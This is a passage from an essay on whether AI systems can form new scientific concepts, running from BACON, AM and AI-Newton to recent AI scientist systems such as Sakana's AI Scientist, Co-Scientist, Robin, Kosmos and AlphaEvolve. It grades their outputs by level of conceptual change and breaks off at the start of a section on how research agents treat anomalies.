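A planet's distance from the Sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so BACON defines D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies them to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies those to get D³/P², which is the same for every planet. These are level 2 terms because each is arithmetic on the two columns that people supplied. Newton's theory implies that D³/P² is proportional to the mass of the Sun, but BACON had no way to make that connection.

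BACON can also define what its designers call intrinsic properties. It needs them when a variable's values are names rather than numbers, such as which wire is in a circuit. Suppose battery A drives currents of 2, 3 and 4 through three wires, and battery B drives currents of 4, 6 and 8 through the same wires.

| Wire | Current from A | Conductance assigned | Current from B | B's current ÷ conductance |
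|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 |

The program gives each wire a number, which is the current that battery A drove through it. Physicists would call this the wire's conductance, a measure of how easily current flows. Dividing A's currents by the conductances gives 1 every time by definition, because the conductances are A's currents. The program also gets a constant, 2, when it divides B's currents by them, and this result was not guaranteed. If B had driven currents of 4, 5 and 9, the results would have been 2, 1.67 and 2.25, and the conductances would not have helped describe battery B.

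The constants, 1 for A and 2 for B, are a second new quantity. They correspond to the batteries' voltages, with battery A's voltage as the unit. The program can now predict currents it has not measured. If a third battery drives a current of 6 through wire 1, its constant is 3, so it should drive 9 and 12 through the other two wires. In *Rediscovering Chemistry with the Bacon System*, Langley, Bradshaw and Simon (1983) report that intrinsic properties played an important part when the program rediscovered Ohm's law, which relates current, voltage and resistance.

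Conductance and voltage are also level 2 concepts, since people can define both with the words "wire", "battery" and "current". But they are good ones, because they let people state as a law what would otherwise be a long list of currents.

BACON formed the concept of specific heat in the same way. Around 1760, Joseph Black used measurements 25 to 35 years old to work out what happens when people mix two substances at different temperatures. Others had assumed that only the amounts mattered, although mercury affected the final temperature less than an equal volume of water did. Black gave each substance a number for how much heat it takes to warm a given mass of it. With water at 1, mercury is 0.0332, so equal masses of water at 20°C and mercury at 80°C settle at about 22°C rather than 50°C.

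BACON first calculated these numbers from mixtures with water and stored them as valid only for such mixtures. When it replaced the water with mercury, the new results were proportional to the old ones, so it dropped the restriction. This broadened the term, which is a small step towards level 3. However, the program's designers had already written the rule for dropping restrictions.

In *The Search for Regularity*, Langley, Zytkow and colleagues (1984) make the bolder claim that BACON "effectively introduced the Kelvin scale", which would be a level 3 change like Thomson's. Given the pressure P, volume V, amount N and Celsius temperature T of a gas, the program produced results that amount to the law PV = 8.32N(T + 273). But it found 8.32 and 2,271.4 as separate constants, and people rearranged the formula so that 273 appeared. The program also made no further use of its results after printing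 them, whereas Thomson's scale gave people a standard for correcting thermometers.

A companion program, GLAUBER, formed categories. Langley and colleagues gave it twelve facts about how substances taste and react. Four of the substances tasted salty, so the program put them in a class and replaced those four facts with one law. Repeating this step produced classes much like the early chemists' acids and alkalis. However, GLAUBER could not handle evidence against a law, so it could not detect when a class it had formed was a mistake.

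BACON's method is still useful for small problems. Miller and Banerjee rebuilt the program in *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data*, and it clearly beat PySR, a modern program for finding equations, in certain settings with little data.

### Why AM found numbers

Douglas Lenat's program AM, from the same period, worked in mathematics, so it had no measurements to explain. According to Langley and Zytkow, it started with about 100 concepts, such as set, list and equality, and made new ones by generalising, specialising and combining them. It eventually arrived at the concepts of natural numbers, multiplication and prime numbers, and it conjectured that every number breaks down into primes in only one way. It used its heuristics mainly to judge which new concepts were interesting enough to pursue.

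In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown explained why AM had worked so well. AM stored its concepts as short programs in the programming language Lisp, and made new ones by changing those programs slightly. Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small change to a short Lisp program about lists often produces another sensible mathematical idea.

AM, for example, reached numbers by changing a test for whether two lists are equal. The original test requires that their first items are equal and that the rest of the lists are equal. Without the condition on first items, the test only checks whether the two lists run out at the same time, and so have the same length. AM could then replace every item in a list with the same symbol, which left one standard list for each length. These lists behave like the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.

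AM found less and less of interest as it moved away from sets and lists, because Lenat had written its heuristics for those. So he built Eurisko, which could also change its own heuristics. A heuristic written in Lisp was long, and a small change usually turned it into nonsense, so Lenat designed a new language that split heuristics into many small parts. In 1981 he won a national game tournament with a fleet of warships he had designed with Eurisko, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit.

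Lenat and Brown's diagnosis partly supports the search view, because AM produced concepts that nobody had written into it. But small, largely mechanical changes could produce those concepts only because a person had chosen a language in which useful concepts lay close together. When Lenat moved from mathematics to heuristics, he had to design another language.

### Inventing a relation in logic

In inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning, a program receives facts and examples and searches for logical rules that connect them. Sometimes the program adds a relation that appears in neither the facts nor the examples, which researchers call predicate invention. In 1988, Stephen Muggleton and Wray Buntine built an early system that did this.

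Suppose the facts say who is whose mother and who is whose father, and the program has to define "grandparent". Using only the words it has, it needs four rules, because a grandparent can be a mother's mother, a mother's father, a father's mother or a father's father. If it invents a relation p, three rules are enough:

- X is p of Y if X is the mother of Y.
- X is p of Y if X is the father of Y.
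- X is a grandparent of Z if X is p of Y and Y is p of Z.

A person reading the rules can see that p means "parent". Defining "great-grandparent" takes eight rules with only "mother" and "father", but still just three with p, so inventing p helps a program built to find short theories. This is another level 2 change, since "mother or father" can always replace p.

### AI-Newton and the two kinds of mass

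*AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built to form physical concepts. It works on 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and slopes. It starts with only the types of object, how they are arranged, and measurements of position, length and time. In each trial it picks one experiment and a few concepts and searches for a combination that stays constant or equals zero. If it finds one that stays constant, it may store it as a new concept and use it in later trials. After up to 1,200 trials it had on average about 90 concepts and 50 general laws, including Newton's second law and the conservation of energy.

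AI-Newton defines mass much as BACON defined conductance. It hangs each ball from the same spring, uses the amount the spring stretches as the ball's mass, and stores the procedure along with the number.

The system forms its concepts of energy by repairing laws that fail. When balls collide elastically, their total kinetic energy (the energy of motion) stays constant, but it does not when a spring is attached to a ball. The system then looks for a simple term that would make the total constant again, and finds the energy stored in the spring. It later adds terms for gravity near the ground and between planets. The conserved total now covers more than motion, which could reasonably count as a level 3 change. The change is limited because the system always repairs such a law by adding to it and could not abandon the search for constant totals.

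AI-Newton can also define mass by how fast a ball bounces on a spring. The stretch of a hanging spring measures gravitational mass and the speed of the bouncing measures inertial mass, the two kinds of mass in Newton's theory. The system detects that the two definitions always give equivalent numbers and keeps only one of them. This is reasonable within Newtonian mechanics, but it removes the puzzle of why two apparently different properties should always be equal, which led Einstein towards general relativity.

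### Einstein's change of concept as a rule

None of these programs was designed to reinterpret a quantity that people already had. Aguilar and Aguirre (2025) try to write down that kind of step in *How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?*, using type theory, a branch of logic that gives every expression a type and so restricts how people can use it. Their rule for concept change is that if x has type A in one context, y has type B in another, and x equals y, then x has both types:

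x : A, y : B, x = y ⟹ x : A ∩ B

They apply the rule to the formula for time that Poincaré called fictitious. The physicist Hendrik Lorentz had used a simpler version of it, which he called local time:

t′ = t − ux/c²

Here u is the Earth's speed relative to a star, x is a position along the direction of motion and c is the speed of light. Lorentz regarded t′ as an aid to calculation, so Aguilar and Aguirre give it the type "artificial".

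Astronomers have to tilt a telescope slightly to catch a star's light, because the Earth is moving, much as rain seems to slant towards someone who is walking. The angle is u/c. One can write the starlight as a wave f(ωt − ky), where y is the direction the light travels, ω gives how fast the wave oscillates in time and k how fast it oscillates in space, so that ω = kc. Replacing t with t′ gives:

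f(ωt − k(u/c)x − ky)

This is a wave tilted by exactly u/c. It has the type "artificial" because it comes from local time, but astronomers observe the same wave, so the rule also gives it the type "empirical". Working backwards from the wave gives local time both types too, so local time could be real time, and real time would then depend on motion. Aguilar and Aguirre base this on the historian John Norton's reconstruction of how Einstein may have reasoned.

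They then wrote a program that searches for this argument as a sequence of eight steps drawn from six operations. With restrictions on which steps it could try, the best search method always succeeded within about 35 attempts. Without them, a method that combined a neural network with statistical guesses needed about 558 attempts, and the two other methods succeeded less than 3% of the time within 1,000 attempts.

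The result is a level 3 change, but the program didn't have to discover it. Aguilar and Aguirre supplied the two starting statements, the types and the conclusion to aim for. They also made the hardest choice, which was to merge the two types rather than reject one. Their paper contains another rule for two equal expressions with different types, which keeps one and rejects the other as inconsistent. They apply it to Einstein's earlier thought that someone moving at the speed of light would see a frozen light wave. The formulas for a frozen wave and a moving wave are the same at a single instant, and Einstein concluded that frozen waves do not exist. He could have rejected local time in the same way. The program never had to choose between the two rules, because its six operations include the merging rule but not the rejecting one. Aguilar and Aguirre suggest that a later version could attach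 probabilities to such conclusions, with a setting for how bold the system should be.

The table shows what people supply to each of these systems and what the system cannot change.

| System | What goes in | What comes out | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BACON | Variables that people chose, and values to try | Numerical laws, ratios, products and intrinsic properties | The heuristics and the permitted forms of law |
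| AM | About 100 concepts, such as set and list | Numbers, multiplication, primes and conjectures | The operations and heuristics |
| Predicate invention | Facts, examples and a relation to define | Rules and new relations | The logical language and the permitted forms of rule |
| AI-Newton | 46 experiments, with positions, lengths and times | About 90 concepts and 50 general laws | Arithmetic and derivatives, templates for concepts, and the search for constants and zeros |
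| Typing-rule search | Two statements with types, and the conclusion to reach | A sequence of steps that connects them | The types and the six operations |

### Whether designers have already done the hard part

David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected that the designers of programs like BACON had done the hard part themselves. As Battleday and Gershman summarise the argument, the designers knew the answer, so they included only the relevant data and arranged it so that the heuristics would work. They also supplied the primitives, the basic terms from which the final theory is built, so the program did not have to find the right ones.

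In the Kepler example, one column is distance from the Sun, which people would have little reason to record unless they already thought, as Copernicus did, that the planets go round the Sun. BACON would not have produced that column by taking ratios and products of the planets' positions in the sky. Langley and colleagues conceded much of this in 1984, writing that BACON's relevant variables are "provided by the programmer" and that a full account of discovery would need other programs to explain where the variables come from.

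One reply is that scientists inherit most of their primitives too. Black got his thermometer and his measurements from other people, who had the same primitives for decades and did not arrive at specific heat, so having the primitives was not enough. This is a fair defence of level 2 achievements, but it does not help with Copernicus, who had to change a primitive.

Another reply is that a system can build its own primitives. AI-Newton defined mass and velocity itself, then used them to form later concepts. Fang and colleagues found that it still discovered the important laws when they removed some of the experiments at random, which counts against the suspicion that they had picked exactly the experiments it needed. But everything AI-Newton defines is an expression in the language they gave it.

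Champion replies to a more general version of the objection, which she calls the "Concept-free Design Argument". The argument rests on the premises that a strongly novel result must change how people conceive of a phenomenon, and that a model built with existing concepts of the phenomenon cannot produce such a change. She rejects the second premise. Designers build many assumptions about what a good solution looks like into a model, but she argues that researchers have to find out by experiment how far these restrict its results.

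Champion argues that fixed "local" theory, meaning theory that defines or explains the thing under study, is what restricts a model. In one of her examples, astronomers gave an algorithm 49 measured attributes of galaxies, and it sorted the galaxies into ten new classes. The astronomers used a good deal of physics to make the measurements but did not tell the algorithm how to divide up galaxies. AI-Newton also does well by this test, since its templates set the form a concept may take but do not include mass or energy.

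Champion's argument refutes the claim that supplied primitives make conceptual change impossible. But she counts it as a success if a model prompts people to change their concepts, and she is less confident that neural networks themselves produce new concepts that are useful to science. Her argument therefore doesn't settle whether the model or the people made the change in any particular case.

### King's judgement in 2026

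Ross King led the project that built Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them in a laboratory. In his August 2026 review of the field, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King writes that AM, Eurisko and similar systems took on a challenge that "remains unresolved": how a machine can transform the language it uses to represent things and invent concepts that its designers did not explicitly specify. Even so, he thinks that progress towards automating Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050 is ahead of schedule.

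He seems too strict about inventing concepts, at least for level 2. Nobody wrote specific heat into BACON or mass into AI-Newton, although people did write the templates that these concepts fit. His judgement about changing the language holds up better. Eurisko probably came closest to doing this, because it could rewrite its own heuristics, but it needed a language that Lenat had designed for the purpose. AI-Newton has to discover velocity separately for each direction because its language has no vectors. Fang and colleagues list vectors among the tools that could be added.

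## What AI scientist and co-scientist systems produced from 2024 to 2026

BACON and its successors could define only what fitted their templates. Research systems built on language models have no such templates, so their output is a better test of whether machines revise concepts. The questions for each system are who set the problem, who chose the variables and the measure of success, what the system produced, and which level of change it reached. Almost everything these systems produced is at level 1. A few outputs meet the wording of level 2, and none clearly reaches level 3.

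### From a topic to a finished paper

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, released the AI Scientist in 2024 and a second version in 2025. Both do machine learning research, where every experiment runs on a computer. The first version needs a person to supply working code, such as a script that trains a small language model on Shakespeare, and it proposes variations on that code. The second version writes its own. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe how the second version gets from a topic to a paper:

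1. A person names a subfield or theme. A language model writes proposals that read like the abstracts of papers, each with a problem, a method and an expected result.
2. The system searches an academic database and drops proposals that look too much like published work.
3. The model writes code for a first experiment and runs it. If the code crashes, the model gets the error message and tries to fix the bug. If it runs, another model checks the graphs.
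4. The system then keeps many versions of the experiment and mostly extends the most promising one, which a model picks by looking at performance figures, training curves and graphs. It first gets a prototype working, then tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and finally removes parts of the method to see which ones matter.
5. A model writes the paper from the notes and graphs and adds citations. An "Automated Reviewer", also a language model, scores the result.

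A run takes several hours, and sometimes more than 15. The system completes its phases in order, so a result can change the next experiment, but the system cannot go back to revise the proposal or reframe the problem.

The developers use the Automated Reviewer to measure the quality of the papers. Yamada and colleagues compared its verdicts with real decisions by a leading conference, ICLR, on papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its agreement rates on accepted and rejected papers, was 66%. Human reviewers also scored 66% in a 2021 experiment at another conference, where two committees judged the same papers. But the Automated Reviewer erred towards leniency, while the human committee erred towards strictness. The Automated Reviewer accepted 83% of the papers that ICLR had accepted and 52% of those that ICLR had rejected.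 The human committee accepted only 48% of the papers that the other committee had accepted and 17% of those that the other committee had rejected. The Automated Reviewer is also assessed by its agreement with past decisions, a standard that gives a paper no particular credit for changing the field's concepts.

The developers also submitted the system's work to human reviewers. They picked three papers from a larger batch and sent them, unedited, to an ICLR workshop on the limitations of deep learning, after telling the reviewers that some submissions came from an AI. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it if the developers had not withdrawn it as planned. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. The developers thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference,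 which accepted 32%.

That paper's title contains a new term, "compositional regularization". Regularization means adding a penalty during training to steer a network towards better-behaved solutions. The system penalised large changes in the network's internal state from one step of the input to the next. The aim was to help the network combine familiar parts in unfamiliar ways, as people do when they understand a new sentence made of known words. The penalty did not help, and the paper reported this as a negative result.

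"Compositional regularization" is a level 2 term by the wording of the scale, but its definition has no clear connection to composition. Stephen Merity and colleagues had proposed almost the same penalty in 2017, under the name "temporal activation regularization" and with a different intended purpose.

### How an old idea passes for a new concept

The AI Scientist is supposed to catch such cases in its second step. Joeran Beel and colleagues tested the first version in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025). They noted that its most enthusiastic reviewers had relied on Sakana's own information. They found that the system often classed well-known ideas as novel, including micro-batching, the practice of splitting each batch of training examples into smaller pieces. Coding errors caused 42% of its experiments to fail.

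An AI research system can easily mistake an old idea for a new one, because it looks for earlier work by searching for words. *How Far Are AI Scientists from Changing the World?* (Xie, Weng and colleagues, 2025) cites Beel's observation that existing systems rely heavily on matching keywords and tend to retrieve classic papers that may be out of date. If a model has learned an idea from its training text and describes it in different words, a search for those words will find little, and the system will take the lack of results as evidence that the idea is new.

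Expert readers can make the same mistake. Earlier studies had asked experts how novel AI-written research ideas were. For *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi instead asked 13 experts which existing work each of 50 AI-written research documents resembled. The experts found that 24% of the documents either matched an earlier paper's method step by step or borrowed heavily from one, and Gupta and Pruthi checked these cases with the earlier papers' authors. The documents did not cite their sources, and plagiarism software did not detect the copying.

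This may explain why Xie and colleagues report in their survey that language models' hypotheses seem about as novel as human experts' when people or machines evaluate them, yet conclude that AI scientists struggle to produce genuinely novel ones. A reader who does not know the source of an idea will probably rate it as new. The 24% would be easier to interpret alongside a figure for proposals by people, who also reinvent things under new names. Even without that comparison, it shows that novelty ratings can't establish that a system has formed a concept.

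Besides letting through old ideas under new names, a filter based on similar wording is liable to discard new ideas that keep old names, which are the ideas level 3 is about. A text that redefines an existing term will look very much like earlier work on that term. Thomson's 1854 account of absolute temperature shared its subject and most of its vocabulary with his 1848 account, so a filter like the AI Scientist's might have rejected it as a repeat.

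A better check is to replace the new term with its definition throughout the paper and see which claims are still new. In the workshop paper, "compositional regularization" becomes a penalty on changes between steps. The remaining new claim is that this penalty did not improve performance on certain tests, which is a level 1 result and possibly a useful one.

### Hypotheses for biologists to test

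Google's Co-Scientist, announced in 2025, proposes hypotheses, and people run the experiments. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as a team of agents, each a copy of Google's Gemini model with its own instructions. A scientist states a goal in ordinary language and can add constraints or ideas. Some agents generate hypotheses, and others criticise, combine and rank them.

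The ranking works like a chess league. Two hypotheses meet in a simulated debate, a model picks the winner, and both ratings change. In the Elo system, which chess players use, a competitor with rating A should beat one with rating B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

so a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time. Across 203 research goals the best ratings kept rising as the system ran for longer. Since a model picks the winners, this shows that the hypotheses got better in the model's judgement.

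Human experts were less decisive. The biologists who had set 11 of the problems ranked the output of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking. The experts rated its hypotheses 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. The instructions defined a novel hypothesis as one that, to the best of the expert's knowledge, had not been published, so these novelty ratings have the weakness that Gupta and Pruthi identified.

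Co-Scientist's best-known result concerns how certain stretches of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Phages are viruses that infect bacteria, and many have a shell that holds their DNA and a tail that attaches to the host. Some stretches of bacterial DNA, called cf-PICIs, can build their own shells, and the same cf-PICIs turn up in different species. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade finding out how, and had not yet published the answer. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist in 2024 and within two days had five ranked explanations. The first matched the team's own answer, that the shells take tails from various phages and the tails let them into different hosts. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*,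 explain that they used a solved question because confirming a new hypothesis can take decades.

Penadés told New Scientist that "everything was already published, but in different bits", and that the other AI systems his team tried did not find the answer. The magazine's article, *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*, also reports that the researchers first believed these elements could only take tails from phages infecting the same cell, and later found that they also pick up tails floating outside. Co-Scientist may have reached the answer because it overlooked that supposed limit. If so, the researchers had to revise an assumption that the system never made. Either way, the answer is level 1, because shells, tails and hosts were all familiar terms.

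In other tests, Co-Scientist was given narrower requests. PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* reports that researchers studying liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, asked it how they might target epigenomic mechanisms, which are chemical changes that affect gene activity without altering the DNA sequence. The system named specific targets, and drugs against them reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells. It also proposed existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia that inhibited cancer cells in a dish, though the developers caution, according to Nature Asia, that the treatments still need rigorous preclinical and clinical study. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that people can mistake a testable hypothesis for a broader discovery. The claim that a drug acts on a particular disease may prove valuable, but it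 uses concepts doctors already have.

The Virtual Lab, from Stanford University, left more decisions to its agents. Kyle Swanson and colleagues described it in *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (2025). A lead agent and several specialist agents hold meetings, while a critic agent looks for mistakes. According to a feature in Nature, users can assign scientific specialities to the Virtual Lab's agents, while Google's agents have fixed roles.

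The researchers asked for antibodies or nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that would bind to a recent variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The agents chose nanobodies and decided to modify four known ones. They picked three existing programs to judge the mutations and combined the outputs into one weighted score. The agents produced 92 designs, which people made and tested. More than 90% could be produced in soluble form. Two bound better to the newer variants JN.1 or KP.3 while still binding to the original virus.

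The weighted score is formally another level 2 term. It helped sort candidates, but any sensible average of the three programs' outputs might have done the same. The result, that certain molecules bind to certain proteins, can be stated without the score.

Robin, built by the research organisation FutureHouse, started from even less. Ali Ghareeb and colleagues report in *Robin* (2025) that they gave it the name of a disease, dry macular degeneration, which slowly destroys central vision. After searching the literature, Robin suggested helping a layer of cells at the back of the eye to engulf the debris that light-sensitive cells shed, and proposed a laboratory test and a list of drugs to try. People ran the tests, and Robin analysed the data. The best drug in the first round blocks an enzyme called ROCK. Robin then proposed measuring gene activity in the treated cells, and found that a gene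 for a pump that removes fats had become more active. In the next round it suggested ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor already used for glaucoma in Japan, which worked better still. The evidence so far comes from cells (Clinical Laboratory International, 2026).

Robin and the Virtual Lab are partial exceptions to the claim that people always supply the framing. Robin chose, without being told, to measure how much debris cells engulf, and that choice determined what would count as success in the laboratory. But both systems filled gaps in the framing they were given by choosing among options in the literature. Neither concluded that a term in the request was poorly defined, for instance that "dry macular degeneration" covers several diseases that need different tests.

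### Open questions and fixed scores

Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse, released Kosmos in November 2025. Given a dataset and a broad research objective, Kosmos works for up to 12 hours. Its many agents analyse data and read papers in parallel, recording what they learn in a shared model of the problem. Ludovico Mitchener and colleagues report in *Kosmos* (2025) that an average run writes about 42,000 lines of code and reads about 1,500 papers.

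Independent scientists checked statements from Kosmos's reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate. The figure was 85.5% for statements about data analysis and 82.1% for statements about the literature, but only 57.9% for statements that combined results into an interpretation. A revised concept would usually appear in these interpretations, so any concept that Kosmos offered at the time needed very careful checking.

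Mitchener and colleagues present seven findings from Kosmos. Three reproduced results from unpublished work or preprints that Kosmos had not read during the run, and they describe the other four as new. Most of the new ones resemble the claim that a high level of a certain protein may reduce scarring of the heart.

*AlphaEvolve* (2025), by Alexander Novikov and colleagues, describes a Google DeepMind system of the same name. The user writes a starting program and a function that scores any program automatically. Gemini models suggest edits, the system runs and scores each edited program, and the best ones become the starting points for further edits. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method, which needs 7 for 2×2 matrices and therefore 7 × 7 = 49 for 4×4. The developers also tried the system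 on more than 50 open mathematical problems, and it matched the best known solution on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

AlphaEvolve cannot change its scoring function, so it works entirely on problems as people have framed them. The fixed scoring function is also why people can trust its results. Anyone can count the 48 multiplications in its matrix multiplication algorithm and check that the answer is right. If a system could revise its own measure of success, a higher score would no longer show that it had improved, and someone would have to judge whether the new measure was better than the old one. Developers who want reliable results therefore have a good reason to build systems that cannot revise their measures.

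### An enzyme system that resembles CRISPR

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running its Claude models had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. CRISPR systems protect bacteria from viruses. A bacterium keeps snippets of DNA from past infections and uses copies of them to direct an enzyme to cut matching genetic material. Biologists have adapted these systems to edit genes.

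The find could eventually lead biologists to revise a concept. They first thought of CRISPR systems as cutting DNA, then widened the idea when they found some that cut RNA. If the new system does something that no known CRISPR system does, they may have to widen the category again or define another one. But as of early October nobody knew its function. Until someone finds out, "resembles CRISPR" describes the enzymes by their likeness to a familiar group, and the claim that they exist is level 1.

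Researchers also dispute who made the discovery. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026). Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, September 2026).

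Anthropic's reply addresses copying but not Mestre's suggestion about guidance, which matters more here. If people told the agents which kinds of gene to look for and what would count as an interesting neighbour, then people supplied the framing and the agents carried out a very large search. If the agents made those choices themselves, they did more than Robin did. A full record of the instructions and human interventions could show which happened. Without one, the case is weak evidence for either view.

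### The best candidates for a new concept

The table compares the systems. "Nominally 2" means that the output defines a new term, but the result can be stated without it.

| System | Who set the problem | Who chose the variables and measure of success | What came out | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | People named a theme, and the system wrote the proposal | The system chose experiments and data, and the developers built the reviewer | Papers, one of them good enough for a workshop | 1, nominally 2 |
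| Co-Scientist | Scientists | Scientists and developers | Drug candidates, drug targets and an explanation of gene transfer | 1 |
| Virtual Lab | Scientists | Agents chose the programs and the score, and people tested binding | 92 nanobodies, two with better binding to new variants | 1, nominally 2 |
| Robin | People named the disease | Robin proposed the process to target and the test | Ripasudil as a candidate drug | 1 |
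| Kosmos | Scientists | Scientists supplied the data, and Kosmos chose the analyses | Seven findings, four of them new | 1, possibly 2 |
| AlphaEvolve | Users | Users wrote the scoring function | Better algorithms and mathematical constructions | 1 |
| Claude's enzyme search | Disputed | Disputed | An enzyme system of unknown function | 1 so far |

The strongest candidate for level 2 is probably one of Kosmos's four new findings. Kosmos used protein measurements from people with Alzheimer's disease to develop a way to determine the order of the molecular events that lead to a build-up of the protein tau in neurons. Ordering the events requires a measure of when in the disease a protein begins to change, which ordinary protein levels do not give directly. Unlike the Virtual Lab's score, this measure lets people state a result, namely which change comes first.

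It is still a modest candidate. Statisticians have long had methods for finding the point at which a trend changes, so the system applied a known kind of quantity to a new problem. Scientists also provided the data and the objective. Other people would have to find the new quantity useful before it could count as more than one good analysis.

There is no good candidate for level 3. The nearest is Co-Scientist's explanation of how cf-PICIs spread, which went beyond a limit that experts had assumed but did not change the meaning of any term. King similarly finds that people largely predetermine the languages in which current systems state hypotheses, and that the systems rarely rebuild their conceptual foundations. On his own scale of scientific autonomy, from 0 to 5, only level 5 requires a system to create new concepts.

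This record probably understates what the systems can do. Developers tend to publish results that other scientists can recognise and check, such as a drug that works in cells or an algorithm with fewer steps. If an agent suggested redrawing a category and a ranking agent marked the idea down as implausible, the published paper would not mention it. Several of these systems also use models from 2024 and 2025, which newer ones far outperform. Yamada and colleagues found that the Automated Reviewer gave the AI Scientist's papers higher scores with each generation of model, but they said it was unclear how far AI could produce anything like the great conceptual leaps of science.

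### When people draw the concept from a machine's result

Perhaps it is natural in these cases for machines to find results and for people to work out the general idea behind them. Mario Krenn, whose search program led physicists to the concept of entanglement by path identity, has long worked this way. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, argue that a machine's solution to a problem nobody could solve must contain ideas that people can learn from. Extracting those ideas is difficult, and with Krenn's search program it usually took weeks.

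Krenn's group therefore introduced Theseus in 2021, an algorithm built to produce solutions that people could understand. It represents a quantum optics experiment as a graph. Each point is the path of a photon, and each line between two points is a source that can send one photon down each of those two paths. The colour of the line gives the photons' state. To find what the experiment produces, one looks for every set of lines that touches each point exactly once.

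In a simple example with four paths, A, B, C and D, blue lines join A to B and C to D, and red lines join A to C and B to D. Only two sets of lines touch every path exactly once: the two blue lines and the two red lines. The four photons are therefore in a quantum combination of all blue and all red, which is a well-known entangled state. Theseus starts with many more lines than it needs, adjusts their strengths until the graph gives the desired state, and then removes lines one at a time as long as the graph still gives that state. The final graph is often simple enough to understand at a glance.

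One of Theseus's tasks was heralded entanglement, in which detecting extra photons shows that an entangled pair exists without destroying the pair. Theseus found a solution for qubits, which have two possible states. Krenn and Champion say that the physicists immediately saw the structure that made it work and extended it to systems with more than two states, so the general idea came from the physicists rather than from Theseus.

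Their criterion for understanding comes from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that someone understands a phenomenon if they can see a theory's characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculation. By that standard, the physicists understood heralded entanglement but Theseus did not, because it would have had to run a new search for each further case.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar example from Go, described by David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of the program, learned on its own the corner sequences that Go players had refined over centuries, then replaced some of them with new ones. Professionals now study and play the new sequences. Dharna and colleagues take such cases as evidence that systems that learn from rewards can create new knowledge. The players still had to work out for themselves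 why the new sequences were good.

The division of labour fails when researchers can't find the idea behind an AI's result. Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used AI to design detectors for gravitational waves, the ripples in space that colliding stars and black holes send out. It produced more than a dozen designs that should in theory be more sensitive than those hundreds of researchers had developed over 20 to 30 years. The physicists could calculate how each design would perform, but after half a year of analysis they still could not explain the underlying idea.

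Theseus and the detector search also could not express a general idea, because they produce graphs and designs, and this is partly why people drew the concepts. A language model can at least attempt an explanation. Krenn and Champion want researchers to build a "Teacher AI" that explains machine-made solutions and sets exercises to check that people have understood them, but they had seen no practical effort toward one. The unexplained detectors would make a good first test. If a system could explain their principle clearly enough for physicists to design another detector by hand, the machine would have supplied the concept as well as the result.

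## How research agents treat contrary evidence and unusual ideas

Many conceptual changes start with an anomaly, a result that doesn't fit current concepts or theory, such as lead's gain in weight or Shechtman's diffraction pattern. An AI system that overlooks such results has little reason to change its concepts. Einstein started instead from a conflict between two successful theories, but he too had to notice that they did not fit together.

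Researchers can notice an anomaly without revising their concepts. Astronomers who proposed the planet Vulcan to explain Mercury's orbit kept Newton's concepts, which was reasonable because most odd results come from an error or from something nobody has seen yet. A scientist who redefined a term after each one would make little progress. So agents that readily revise their hypotheses may still be unable to revise concepts, but if they seldom revise even a hypothesis, that is a reason to doubt that they can.

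### What agents do with their results

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, analysed more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. In four of the domains, the agent mainly has to carry out a known procedure, such as simulating a molten material or operating an atomic force microscope. In a fifth, it plans how to synthesise a molecule by searching through many possible routes. In the other three, it has to work out the structure of a molecule from its spectra, the metal ions in a solution, or the layout of a network of resistors. In the ion task, a simulator calculates what happens when the agent adds a reagent or holds a sample in a flame. The sample is limited, so the agent cannot try everything.

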